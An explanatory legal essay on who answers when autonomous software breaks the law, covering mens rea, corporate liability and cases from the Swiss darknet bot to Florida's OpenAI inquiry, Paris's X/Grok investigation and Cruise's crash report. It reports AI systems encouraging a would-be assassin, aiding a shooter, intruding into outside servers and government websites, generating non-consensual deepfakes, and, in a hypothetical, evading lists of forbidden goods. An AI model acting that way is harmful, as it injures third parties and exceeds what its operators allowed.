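# How prosecutors and courts have handled autonomous software that broke the law

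## What the law needs before someone answers for a program's act

Autonomous software chooses at least some of its actions without a person approving each one. It ranges from a script that buys random goods online to an AI agent, which uses an AI model and tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps. Such programs have bought drugs, manipulated markets, defamed people, run red lights and broken into other companies' computers. Because no court can convict a program, prosecutors, regulators and judges in the United States and Europe have had to find a person or company to answer for what the software did, or let the matter drop.

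The parties who might answer for a program's act are usually the maker, who develops the software, the operator, who runs or deploys it, and the user, who gives it a task. One party may be all three. The word "agent" in "AI agent" is a technical label. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, and software is not a person.

### A program cannot be a defendant

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Humans and companies are legal persons, but software is not. According to *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, so any claim or charge must be brought against a person or company behind it. American courts also begin with the view that software is not a legal person. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026)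 reports that in 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called an AI assistant a tool and not a person.

Some American states have written the rule into statute. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, adds Tennessee. Under a more detailed bill pending in Ohio, an AI system could not own property, hold a leadership position in a business or bear liability (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025).

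In an English case, Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that he meant to kill the Queen, and the chatbot encouraged him. Police later arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that a human who had written those messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts accept even a few approving words as encouragement. The judge who sentenced Chail in 2023 found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason for his crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot itself was culpable and did not focus on the company that ran it.

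Legislatures could change the rule, since they create legal personality. One reason to do so, according to the Law Commission, is that holding programs themselves legally responsible would fill gaps in liability. But makers could then use their own software to avoid liability, and a judgment against a program would be meaningless unless the program had its own money.

### The act and the mental state

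For most crimes, a prosecutor must prove both a prohibited act and a mental state (*mens rea*). The act requirement is awkward for software because the Model Penal Code, a model statute on which many American states have drawn, defines an act as "a bodily movement" (Open Casebook, *MPC Excerpts*), and a program has no body. A prosecutor can point to a person who typed an instruction, launched the program, or failed to stop it when legally required to.

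Mental states form a ladder:

- **Intent:** the defendant aimed to do the prohibited thing or bring about the prohibited result.
- **Knowledge:** the defendant was aware of the facts that made the act criminal, or was practically certain of the result, without necessarily wanting it.
- **Recklessness:** the defendant was aware of a serious and unjustified risk and went ahead.
- **Negligence:** the defendant failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, whether or not he noticed the risk. Criminal statutes that punish negligence often demand a gross failure.

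Except under strict liability, each offence specifies the level of fault that the prosecutor must prove, and proof of a higher level generally satisfies a lower one. For strict liability offences, which include many traffic offences, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove any mental state or carelessness.

Autonomous software mostly causes trouble for crimes that require proof of knowledge or recklessness. The Law Commission gives the example of a company whose AI system writes to investors without anyone checking the messages, and learns that false statements sell better. English law makes it a crime to mislead investors knowingly or recklessly. The company's staff did not know of any particular false statement, so knowledge is hard to prove. To prove recklessness, the prosecutor would have to show that the company was aware the system might send falsehoods and took that risk unreasonably.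 If careful testing had made the risk look remote, the prosecutor could fail to prove recklessness too, and nobody would be criminally liable for the false statements that lost investors money.

Under an old doctrine, a person who has the mental state a crime requires can be guilty of it even if an innocent person performed the act. A poisoner who has an unsuspecting waiter carry the cup is guilty of murder, and the waiter is his innocent agent. According to a textbook chapter, *Model Penal Code*, the defendant must have the required mental state and must cause an "innocent or irresponsible person" to do the act. The Kentucky Revised Statutes section *Liability for conduct of innocent or irresponsible person* extends that phrase to anyone who is not guilty because of legal incapacity, ignorance of the criminal purpose, or any other factor that rules out the mental state.

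Software fits the purpose of this doctrine better than its wording, since the statutes refer to a *person*. A court can avoid the problem by treating the program as a thing, like a trap or a timer, so that whoever started it performed the act himself. Either reading gives the same result. The doctrine attributes the act to the human behind the program, but it cannot supply a mental state he lacked. Krook applies it to the reverse case, in which AI agents hire people through online job platforms. A courier who doesn't know he is carrying stolen goods is innocent, the agent that hired him cannot be guilty, and the user may have asked for something lawful.

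### How a company becomes guilty

A company is a legal person without a mind, so courts attribute an employee's intent to it. American federal law allows this broadly. Under the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, a company is criminally liable for an employee's crime if the employee acted within the scope of his duties and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. The employee is covered whatever his rank, and the company is liable even if it forbade the conduct. Luskin (2020), in *Caring About Corporate Due Care*, complains that even a robust compliance programme is irrelevant to guilt. But the rule still requires a guilty employee. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing blame through AI systems, criticises the rule mainly for this requirement, because a harmful act by software may involve no human whose intent a court could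 impute to the company.

English law was long much stricter about whose guilt could be attributed to a company. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* sets out the traditional test, under which the guilty person had to be the company's "directing mind and will". In practice that meant the board. Parliament relaxed the test for economic crimes in December 2023, and section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 relaxed it for every offence from 29 June 2026. A company is now guilty if a senior manager commits the crime within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, whatever their title. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that this is harsher than the American rule in one respect, because the manager need not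 have meant to benefit the company, which could even be the victim.

England has two further ways to convict a company, which courts can fine but not imprison. For a few offences, including bribery and, for large organisations, fraud, a company is guilty if it failed to prevent a person associated with it from committing the crime, unless it had adequate or reasonable prevention procedures. For strict liability offences, an employer may be liable for what employees do in the course of their work. Both require a human or corporate wrongdoer, so neither would obviously apply to a program acting alone.

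### Three kinds of proceeding

A criminal charge is only one way to make someone answer, and the other two demand less proof.

| Proceeding | Who brings it | Usual standard of proof | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Public prosecutors | Beyond reasonable doubt | Fine; prison for humans; deferred prosecution agreement; acquittal |
| Regulatory | An agency with power over the field, such as finance, transport or consumer protection | More likely than not | Penalty; order to stop or change a practice; loss of a licence; settlement |
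| Civil | The injured person or company, sometimes a government | More likely than not | Damages; court order (injunction); settlement; dismissal |

In a deferred prosecution agreement, the prosecutor files charges against a company and later drops them if the company pays and meets set conditions. A preliminary injunction binds a party until the court decides the case, and a judge grants it based partly on who is likely to win. The same incident can lead to all three kinds of proceeding at once.

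Civil claims for harm by software mostly take one of four forms, and negligence is the main one where no contract settles the matter. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused foreseeable harm. The Law Commission doubts that software's unpredictability makes the harm unforeseeable. Its example is a thoroughly tested household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Courts can treat even a very small risk as foreseeable, and the claimant need not show that the exact mechanism was foreseeable. The makers' better defence is that they took every reasonable precaution and so breached no duty.

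Under product liability, a producer pays for harm that its defective product causes, even if the claimant can't prove carelessness. European countries adopted these rules from the 1980s, partly because producers were so distant from the people they injured. Claimants may still have to argue about whether a program is a "product" and what makes it defective.

An employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a judge-led group that issues guidance on law and technology, rejected extending this rule to software that does an employee's job. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* summarises the Taskforce's reasoning that an AI tool is not a person and so commits no wrong for which an employer could be liable. The employer could still be liable for an employee who uses the tool carelessly.

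Finally, public nuisance covers interference with a right the public shares, such as clean air or a passable road. A government can ask a court to stop the interference without waiting for an injured individual to sue.

### One purchase, four states of knowledge

Suppose the purchasing manager of a small paint company tells an AI agent to buy cheap solvents. The agent orders a drum of a banned solvent, which leaks, burns a delivery driver and sends fumes into the street. Suppose also that knowingly buying this solvent is a serious crime, recklessly buying it is a lesser one, and importing it is a strict liability offence punishable by a fine.

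If the manager wanted the banned solvent and worded his instructions to get it, he has the mental state for the serious crime. It makes no difference that software placed the order. In the United States the company is also guilty, because buying solvents is his job and he meant to save it money. In England the company's guilt depends on whether he counts as a senior manager, and in a small firm he may well. The driver can sue, and a regulator can act.

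Now suppose he wanted only something cheap, but had watched the agent try to buy the banned product a month earlier. A colleague cancelled that order, and he left the agent running because it was saving money. He didn't intend this purchase or know about it, so the serious charge probably fails unless the prosecutor can show that he deliberately avoided finding out. His conduct does fit recklessness. The colleague's cancellation is the most important evidence because it proves he knew of the risk.

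The outcome is different if the manager never saw a bad order because he never looked. A competent buyer would have blocked restricted substances before letting the agent spend anything. But recklessness requires awareness, and he had none, so neither he nor the company can be convicted of the serious or the lesser crime. The import offence, any action the regulator can take, and the driver's negligence claim remain, and the negligence claim is now the strongest case.

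Finally, suppose he tested the agent, gave it a list of forbidden substances and checked its early orders, but the agent then bought the solvent under an obscure trade name that no reasonable check would have caught. The negligence claim fails because he took proper care. The import offence still applies because it doesn't depend on what he knew. If the legislature had required a mental state for that offence too, there would have been no crime. The driver may have a product liability claim against the agent's maker, if the court accepts that the software is a product and was defective. The city can still seek an order to clear the fumes, and once someone has told the company about them, it can hardly plead ignorance for leaving them there.

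Prosecutors and courts need to examine the maker's knowledge separately from the operator's. If customers had already reported that the agent evaded lists of forbidden goods, and the maker kept selling it unchanged, the maker may have been reckless and the operator blameless. The Law Commission calls cases where nobody is liable "liability gaps", but adds that they are not unique to AI. Many harms that people do to each other carry no liability either, and whether a particular gap is acceptable is a question of policy.

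### How incidents reach the record

Few disputes of this kind have produced a judgment. *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), from the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court, describes AI liability as an area where few cases have reached the courts, and the law firm ZwillGen quotes the Ninth Circuit as finding "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for AI agents. New statutes are also slow to produce cases. According to Slaughter and May, English prosecutors had brought no proceedings under the 2023 senior manager test as of May 2026.

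Several things can prevent a judge from ruling on an incident. Someone must notice that a program did the harm, and the company that ran it may be the only party able to know. If that company tells nobody, no case follows. A prosecutor may decline to charge, often without publishing reasons. Civil claimants tend to settle, frequently on confidential terms. Deferred prosecution agreements provide a fuller public record, because the Department of Justice normally publishes them with an agreed statement of facts, but the two sides negotiate that statement and no court tests the legal theory.

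The reported cases are therefore a biased sample. They probably lean towards harm that outsiders could see, such as a car crash or a published falsehood, and towards disputes in which one side had the money and motive to refuse a settlement. Counting their convictions and acquittals would be a poor way to estimate how often software breaks the law or how often someone is held responsible. The courts' reasoning is more useful because later prosecutors and claimants have to work with it.

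## Deciding whether to prosecute at all

Besides charging someone or dropping the matter, prosecutors who learn that a program has broken the law can seize it and whatever it obtained, or open an investigation. Sometimes the police simply ask the owner to switch the program off. Authorities in Switzerland, the Netherlands, Florida and France have between them tried all three of these alternatives since 2015. None is known to have put a program's maker or operator on trial, though the French inquiry has come closest.

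### The Random Darknet Shopper

In autumn 2014 the Swiss artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, wrote a shopping program called the Random Darknet Shopper for an exhibition at the Kunst Halle St. Gallen in Switzerland. Each week it had $100 in bitcoin to spend on Agora, a marketplace on the darknet, the part of the internet that people reach only through anonymising software. The bot picked one item at random from those within its budget, as Weisskopf explained in CoinDesk's *Here's How a Dark Market Bot Sent Ecstasy to an Art Gallery* (2014). It paid the seller and supplied the gallery's address, and the artists displayed whatever arrived.

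Next Nature (2015) lists counterfeit jeans, a baseball cap with a hidden camera, a passport scan and a Visa platinum card among the bot's purchases. CoinDesk adds contraband cigarettes from Moldova and a set of master keys for communal gates and storage areas in the UK. The bot also bought ten ecstasy pills, which cost $48 according to The Daily Dot's *Drug-buying robot arrested in Switzerland* (2015). They came vacuum-sealed inside a DVD case.

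The exhibition closed on 11 January 2015, and the next day the St. Gallen public prosecutor's office seized all the purchases and the bot itself. The stated purpose, which Sophos (2015) quotes from the artists' blog, was to destroy the drugs so that they could not endanger third parties. A seizure on that ground needs no theory about who committed a crime, because it is aimed at a dangerous object. The timing also makes some sense, since the pills had been on display for weeks and would have had to be moved once the show closed.

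Three months later the prosecutor returned everything except the ecstasy, which the authorities destroyed after it tested positive for MDMA. Nobody had charged the artists or the bot, although Dazed reports the artists' statement that both had been "cleared of all charges". Vice reports that the artists spent those three months expecting to be charged with drug possession, then learned that they would not be.

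According to the artists' blog, quoted by Vice, the prosecutor accepted that possessing the ecstasy was "a reasonable means for the purpose of sparking public debate" about the exhibition's questions. The prosecutor also found that the public interest in those questions outweighed the small risk that the displayed drugs posed to other people. Thomas Hansjakob, whom Revilla calls a spokesman for the St. Gallen police in *A robot has been arrested for buying drugs with Bitcoin*, explained more plainly that nobody could have taken the pills from the display and that the artists never meant to sell or consume them.

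The prosecutor therefore decided that the possession was justified, a narrower decision than finding that no criminal statute covered what the artists did. Under Article 319 of the *Swiss Criminal Procedure Code* (2007), a prosecutor must abandon a case if the conduct lacks an element of the offence or, as a separate ground, if something justifies the conduct. The reasoning that the artists reported fits the second ground much better. It leaves open whether they had intended, or at least accepted, that their program would buy drugs.

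The prosecutor could avoid that question because the offence under investigation was possession. The bot did the shopping on Agora, but people unpacked the DVD case, announced on a blog that ten ecstasy pills had arrived, and exhibited them. The pills were already on show by mid-November, when CoinDesk published its interview with Weisskopf, and the bot still had four weeks of shopping left. The bot's random choice hardly mattered to the question of possession. Weisskopf disputed even possession, telling Vice that it usually means the police find drugs in somebody's pockets, and nobody had found any in hers.

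A charge over the purchase would have been more difficult. Ryan Calo, an American law professor, had discussed an almost identical hypothetical before the case arose. His *A Robot Really Committed A Crime* suggests that a person who programs a bot to buy at random may lack a guilty mind because "she intended to surprise herself, not to purchase contraband". He was less sure that the real artists lacked one. In a passage in The Mary Sue's *Welp, Computers are Ordering Illegal Drugs From the Internet Now*, he argues that a statute against *knowingly* buying drugs might not cover them, but a statute against *recklessly* doing so might, since they could be substantially certain that something unlawful would result. He adds that leaving the bot on the darknet until it produced contraband "seems hard to distinguish from intent".

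The case against the artists depends largely on how specific their foresight had to be. A prosecutor could easily show that a random buyer on Agora would eventually buy something illegal. (Vice counts twelve of the thirteen purchases as legal, which can't be right if the jeans were counterfeit and the passport scan was bogus.) But a drug offence concerns drugs, and the artists could reply that they foresaw contraband in general, but had no more reason to expect ecstasy than anything else on the market.

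That reply would probably have been weaker in St. Gallen than in an American court. Under Article 12 of the Swiss Criminal Code, a person acts intentionally if he thinks an offence is possible and accepts that it may happen, even if he doesn't want it to. A prosecutor could have used the artists' own statements to prove acceptance. In Exposing the Invisible's *Anonymity*, Smoljo says they were trying to make a piece of art outside their control, and Next Nature quotes him as saying they were responsible for everything the bot did because they had executed the code. A defence lawyer would answer that taking responsibility for a result afterwards doesn't prove they accepted it beforehand.

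Scholars have since used the case to ask whether a program could satisfy the elements of a crime. Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, examine whether an AI system can perform the criminal act and have the matching mental state and the capacities that responsibility requires. They conclude that it can perform the act, according to the summary in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), and they divide the mental state into knowledge and desire. This analysis would not have helped the St. Gallen prosecutor, who had no way to charge a program regardless of its mental state.

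Smoljo told Vice that the decision seemed to let artists buy drugs for use as art, and he guessed that prosecutors could not allow that. The bot was shopping again before the end of 2015. Naked Security's *Robot that was “busted” for buying drugs on the Dark Web* reports that its new purchases included a knock-off Lacoste polo shirt from Thailand for $35. By then the artists knew from experience what the bot was likely to buy, so a second delivery of ecstasy would have been very hard to defend as a surprise. The argument from public debate would have been as strong as before, or slightly weaker for being repeated.

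### A death threat that nobody wrote

In February 2015, a month after the seizure in St. Gallen, Dutch police visited Jeffry van der Goot, a 28-year-old software developer in Amsterdam, about a tweet from his account. According to Naked Security's *Robot tweets “I seriously want to kill people”, prompts police response*, the account had posted those words about an upcoming event in the city. The tweet came from a bot that took random chunks of van der Goot's own tweets and tried to recombine them into sentences that made sense, as Splinter's *After Twitter bot makes death threat, its owner gets questioned by police* explains. Somebody else had developed the bot, and it had posted the threat in reply to another bot.

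The police questioned van der Goot because he owned the account. They might have gone to the developer instead, but van der Goot was easier to find and was the one who could take the bot down. In tweets that QC Voices quotes, he called it "an interesting legal angle" that the police had come to him over a threat made of randomly generated words. He deleted the bot at their request, and that seems to have ended the matter. Much of the story comes from his own tweets, and Digital Journal's *Police question man after Twitter bot makes death threats* repeats a warning that it might have been a hoax.

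A prosecution would probably have failed. Threat offences generally require that the defendant meant to threaten someone, or at least realised that his words might be taken that way. Van der Goot didn't know what the bot was going to say. He also had less reason to expect trouble than the Swiss artists did, because drugs are common on darknet markets, while a scrambled version of one programmer's tweets will usually be harmless nonsense.

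But if he had left the bot running after the visit and it had posted a second threat, he could not have pleaded ignorance again. He would have been in much the same position as the purchasing manager who had already watched his agent try to order a banned solvent. By asking him to delete the bot, the police removed the immediate problem and made sure he knew of the risk. For a first incident in which nobody was hurt, that was probably a better use of their time than a charge.

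### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The accused man, Phoenix Ikner, had used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT before the attack. On 9 April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an inquiry into the company's role. He also cited prompts that allegedly encouraged self-harm and questions about OpenAI's international data practices (WFSU, 2026). Twelve days later he announced a criminal investigation. The Office of Statewide Prosecution had already made an initial review of the ChatGPT conversations, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

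Uthmeier said that Ikner had asked ChatGPT to help him choose a gun and matching ammunition, and to tell him when the campus would be most crowded (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Ikner also asked whether a gun would be useful at short range.

Uthmeier's legal theory is accomplice liability. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime that another person then commits or attempts is a principal in the first degree, so the law treats the helper like the person who carried out the crime. In remarks quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Uthmeier argued that if the bot were a person, prosecutors would charge it as a principal in first-degree murder. He conceded that the bot isn't a person, but said that corporations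 can be criminally liable and that the state needed to find out whether OpenAI was.

The comparison with a person helps the prosecution less than it seems to, because an accomplice normally has to intend that the crime take place. If a human had answered a string of questions about guns and then told the questioner when the campus was busiest, a jury could infer that intention, at least if the conversation made the purpose clear. To convict OpenAI, prosecutors would have to find the intention somewhere in the company, and no employee wrote the answers. Unless somebody at OpenAI read the conversation before the shooting, nobody there knew of the plan or wanted it to succeed. The company could also argue that each answer gave only facts that Ikner could have found elsewhere.

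The subpoenas suggest that the prosecutors see this difficulty. According to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026), they cover OpenAI's policies on training its model to deal with users who threaten to harm themselves or others. Such documents are unlikely to prove that anyone intended a murder, but they could show that staff knew ChatGPT handled violent users badly and released it anyway, which is evidence of recklessness or gross negligence. That evidence would fit manslaughter better than murder, since Florida's manslaughter statute covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence". Prosecutors would still have to prove that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the deaths, which may be difficult if the gunman would have attacked the campus without those answers.

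The English judge who sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail took nearly the opposite course, dealing with Chail and not with the chatbot's company. Florida also has a human defendant, but Uthmeier is investigating the company too.

On 1 June 2026 he sued OpenAI in a civil case. On 28 September he asked the court in that case for a temporary injunction, a much more drastic step than the subpoenas. Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, reports that he wanted the judge to stop the company from developing new models until additional safety measures were in place. He also asked for immediate restrictions on how ChatGPT operates in Florida. The grounds had broadened well beyond the shooting. According to Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, they included harm to minors and a series of incidents in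 which OpenAI's systems had hacked into outside servers and infiltrated government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge. (No prosecutor is known to have charged anyone over the 2026 intrusions.)

Uthmeier says OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). If a court accepts that reading, it would help him in the civil case, which concerns what the company's systems may do next. It would help the criminal investigation less, because recklessness depends on what the company was aware of at the time, and an admission about events in 2026 is weak evidence of what its staff knew in April 2025.

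In a civil case, Uthmeier also does not have to prove a guilty mind or tie the murder to any individual, and he can seek an injunction on a lower standard of proof. But a state judge may hesitate to halt product development at a company whose models people use worldwide, particularly before a trial. The request was pending at the end of September 2026. Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, still described the criminal matter as an investigation into possible charges.

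### The Paris investigation of X and Grok

The Paris prosecutors opened their inquiry in January 2025 after a French lawmaker complained that X, Elon Musk's social network, might be using biased or manipulated algorithms that could distort public debate and allow foreign interference. DW reports that the prosecutors widened the inquiry after Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company xAI that is available through X, generated posts denying the Holocaust and produced sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people).

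In early January 2026, the prosecutors added the deepfakes to their existing case after two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel, contacted them. Grok had generated and published thousands of these images without the consent of the people they showed. The prosecutors noted that the offence carries up to two years in prison and a fine of €60,000, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*, which also reports the addition to the case. They could move quickly because they were already investigating the same company.

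On 3 February 2026 the prosecutors' cybercrime unit searched X's Paris offices with help from the EU police agency Europol. According to PBS, the suspected offences include complicity in holding and distributing sexual images of children, and offences concerning sexual deepfakes, the denial of crimes against humanity and the manipulation of an automated data system. The prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April and called X employees as witnesses.

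*France summons Musk for questioning as X deepfake backlash grows* reports that the summonses addressed Musk and Yaccarino as "de facto and de jure managers" of X at the time of the events. That wording partly solves Florida's problem, because the French prosecutors can ask what the people in charge knew and allowed and don't have to begin with an engineer who knew about a particular image. It fits Yaccarino less well than Musk. She had resigned in July 2025, months before the flood of deepfakes, so the deepfake part of the inquiry can hardly be about her decisions.

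X denied wrongdoing and called the search "an abusive act of law enforcement theater" in a statement that LexisNexis quotes. It had earlier described the inquiry as an attack on free speech, according to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk’s X Targeted in Paris Prosecutors’ Raid*. Musk called it politically motivated and did not appear on 20 April.

The prosecutors continued the case despite his absence. On 7 May they opened a judicial investigation, which puts independent investigating judges in charge. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies (X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and xAI) under formal investigation. This is the nearest French equivalent to being charged, although the judges can still end the case without a trial. The judges could summon the suspects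 to place them under formal investigation or, if they failed to come, issue a warrant with the same legal effect.

In late August the judges had apparently not done so in Musk's case, since Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutors' office, was still calling for it. She made the call in a book, *Cybercombattante*, due out on 2 September, according to *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026). Pressing a pending case in a book is unusual for a prosecutor, and probably makes it easier for Musk to claim that the office is biased against him.

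### Why the outcomes differed

| Case | Harm | Who could answer | Free expression | Offence in view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Darknet Shopper | Ten pills in a display | Two artists who accepted responsibility | Decisive in the artists' favour | Drug possession | Seizure, then no charge |
| Dutch Twitter bot | An alarming message | The owner of the account | No reported role | Making a threat | Questioning and deletion |
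| ChatGPT in Florida | Two deaths, six people wounded | A company, with no employee named so far | No reported role | Aiding a murder | Open criminal inquiry and a civil suit |
| Grok in Paris | Sexual images, some of minors, and Holocaust denial | Three companies and two managers | X's main public objection | Complicity, deepfakes, denial of crimes against humanity | Judicial investigation |

The amount of harm explains much of how hard the authorities pursued a case. The St. Gallen prosecutor could easily be lenient about pills that nobody swallowed, while an attorney general would find it difficult to do nothing after a gunman had killed two people on a campus in his state. But serious harm doesn't make a conviction easier. The gravest offences tend to require the most culpable mental states, and a prosecutor who responds to a death by charging murder must prove such a mental state, which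 is the hardest thing to prove about a company whose software acted without anyone watching.

In both 2015 cases, the police could also deal with an individual who could fix the problem himself, either because he had come forward or because they could visit him. A large company has no such person, and a prosecutor may decide that the evidence doesn't support charging the company either, as one in Arizona did after Uber's self-driving test car caused a death. France avoids part of this difficulty by starting with the managers, but the most important manager lives abroad and can ignore an invitation to be interviewed.

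Free expression has so far helped only the artists. Their exhibition was the expression, the drugs were a small part of it, and the prosecutor weighed the exhibition's value before any court became involved. The French inquiry into X began with political posts and the algorithm that ranks them, and X's argument is stronger there than it is for sexual images of people who never agreed to them.

The decision to prosecute depends heavily on which offences a country has. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, but the American constitution generally protects it, so the same Grok post can start a criminal investigation in Paris and give a prosecutor in Tallahassee nothing to charge. When a law bans particular content, as drug laws ban possessing particular substances, prosecutors can start a case without attributing an intention to the program. The French judges would still need to connect the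 posts to Musk, Yaccarino or the companies, using evidence of how Grok came to write them and who knew that it might.

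## Establishing what the software did

Prosecutors can't show who is responsible for a program's act until they establish what the program did and why. The company under suspicion usually holds the records they need, and often only its engineers can interpret them. California has accused OpenAI of withholding records, and in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash, the two sides fought over the car's crash data.

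Running the program again may not show what it did the first time. An ordinary accounting program generally gives the same result from the same input, so an outside expert can repeat the calculation and look for the error. But an AI model usually chooses its output partly at random, and its maker may have updated it since the incident. An agent also reacts to websites, which may have changed. A rerun that goes wrong shows that the model can misbehave in that way, but even a hundred clean reruns don't prove that it behaved well on the day. Asking the model to explain its act doesn't settle the question either, because the explanation is newly generated text and may not match the actual cause. Probable Futures, a British research project on AI in policing, argues that developers and prosecutors should bear the burden of showing that AI outputs are reliable, because those outputs are probabilistic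 and uncertain.

### The Cruise crash report

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to the US Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. She was critically injured.

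Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The morning after the crash, Cruise employees described it to NHTSA on a video call but left out the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems stopped the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report. The report had to describe events before, during and after the crash, but it also left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but never corrected the written account, even in a further report ten days after the crash.

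Fortune (2024) reports that California suspended Cruise's licence to operate driverless cars, and that the company's parent faced a Justice Department investigation in January 2024. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for not fully reporting the incident, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, which also says the company had temporarily stopped all operations. CarPro's *GM's Cruise Fined $2 Million for Falsifying Crash Records* reports that Cruise also had to give NHTSA a plan to comply better with the crash reporting rules.

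In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. Cruise admitted the charge and signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. The agreement required Cruise to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year.

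The criminal charge concerned the report, not the driving. E&E News' *Cruise pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident* points out that the Cruise car had not caused the accident. That is true of the first collision, but the software did cause the dragging. Charging someone over the dragging would probably have required evidence that people at Cruise knew the car might pull over with a person underneath it, or had been grossly careless about that risk. The report was much easier to prosecute because employees had prepared it. Prosecutors could look for the necessary intent in those employees and attribute it to the company under the ordinary American rule.

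At a trial, Cruise's lawyers could still have argued that the company left the dragging out of its first report because of confusion and wasn't trying to hide it, since it gave the regulator a video of the dragging the same day. The prosecutors' best reply would have been the later report, which still left out the dragging even though Cruise had had ten days to notice the omission.

The prosecutors' reasons for the deal also show how much they depended on the suspect. They gave Cruise credit for its internal investigation, for making witnesses available, and for sharing information that the government could not otherwise have obtained. Cruise offered this help only after learning that the government was investigating. The penalty was modest for a serious false report, but without the company's cooperation the prosecutors might have had a weaker case.

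The case suggests that a duty to report accidents would be useful for other kinds of software too, even when the accidents themselves are hard to prosecute. Someone would have to describe what happened, and a false description can itself be a crime.

### The presumption that computers work

In England and Wales, a prosecutor who relies on a computer's output doesn't have to begin by proving that the computer was working. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a computer-produced document out of evidence unless the party relying on it showed that there was no reasonable ground to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that either the computer had been operating properly or any fault had not affected the document. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the Law Commission recommended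 repeal in 1997 and Parliament repealed the section in a 1999 Act. Since 2000 the courts have applied a common-law presumption that the computer was working.

Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, quotes the classic wording, under which courts presume that "mechanical instruments were in order" unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defence shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it worked. This is hard for a defendant to show because the evidence of a fault is normally inside the system, and Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* notes that a defendant is unlikely to have that evidence without access to the computer. The defendant cannot count on a judge to order access, since IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) complains that judges often refuse disclosure orders in disputes over computer evidence.

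The Post Office prosecutions are the best-known failure to establish what software did. The Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system designed by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed shortfalls in a branch's accounts, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster who ran the branch to explain the missing money. According to The Justice Gap, prosecutors used Horizon evidence against 736 people over almost 15 years. Computer Weekly reports that a High Court case that ended in December 2019 established that computer errors had caused shortfalls blamed on subpostmasters. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal found 39 convictions unsafe, and the government later decided to overturn hundreds more.

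Sources disagree about how much the presumption contributed to this. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. A second article in The Justice Gap argues that the repeal of section 69 made Horizon evidence easier to admit but did not prove it accurate, and asks why defence lawyers failed to challenge it. Those lawyers do seem partly to blame, and the prosecutor more so, because it kept relying on a faulty system. But a presumption can affect a case without anyone mentioning it. The Post Office did not have to begin by proving that Horizon worked, so a subpostmaster who could say only that the figures were wrong had nothing to counter them with.

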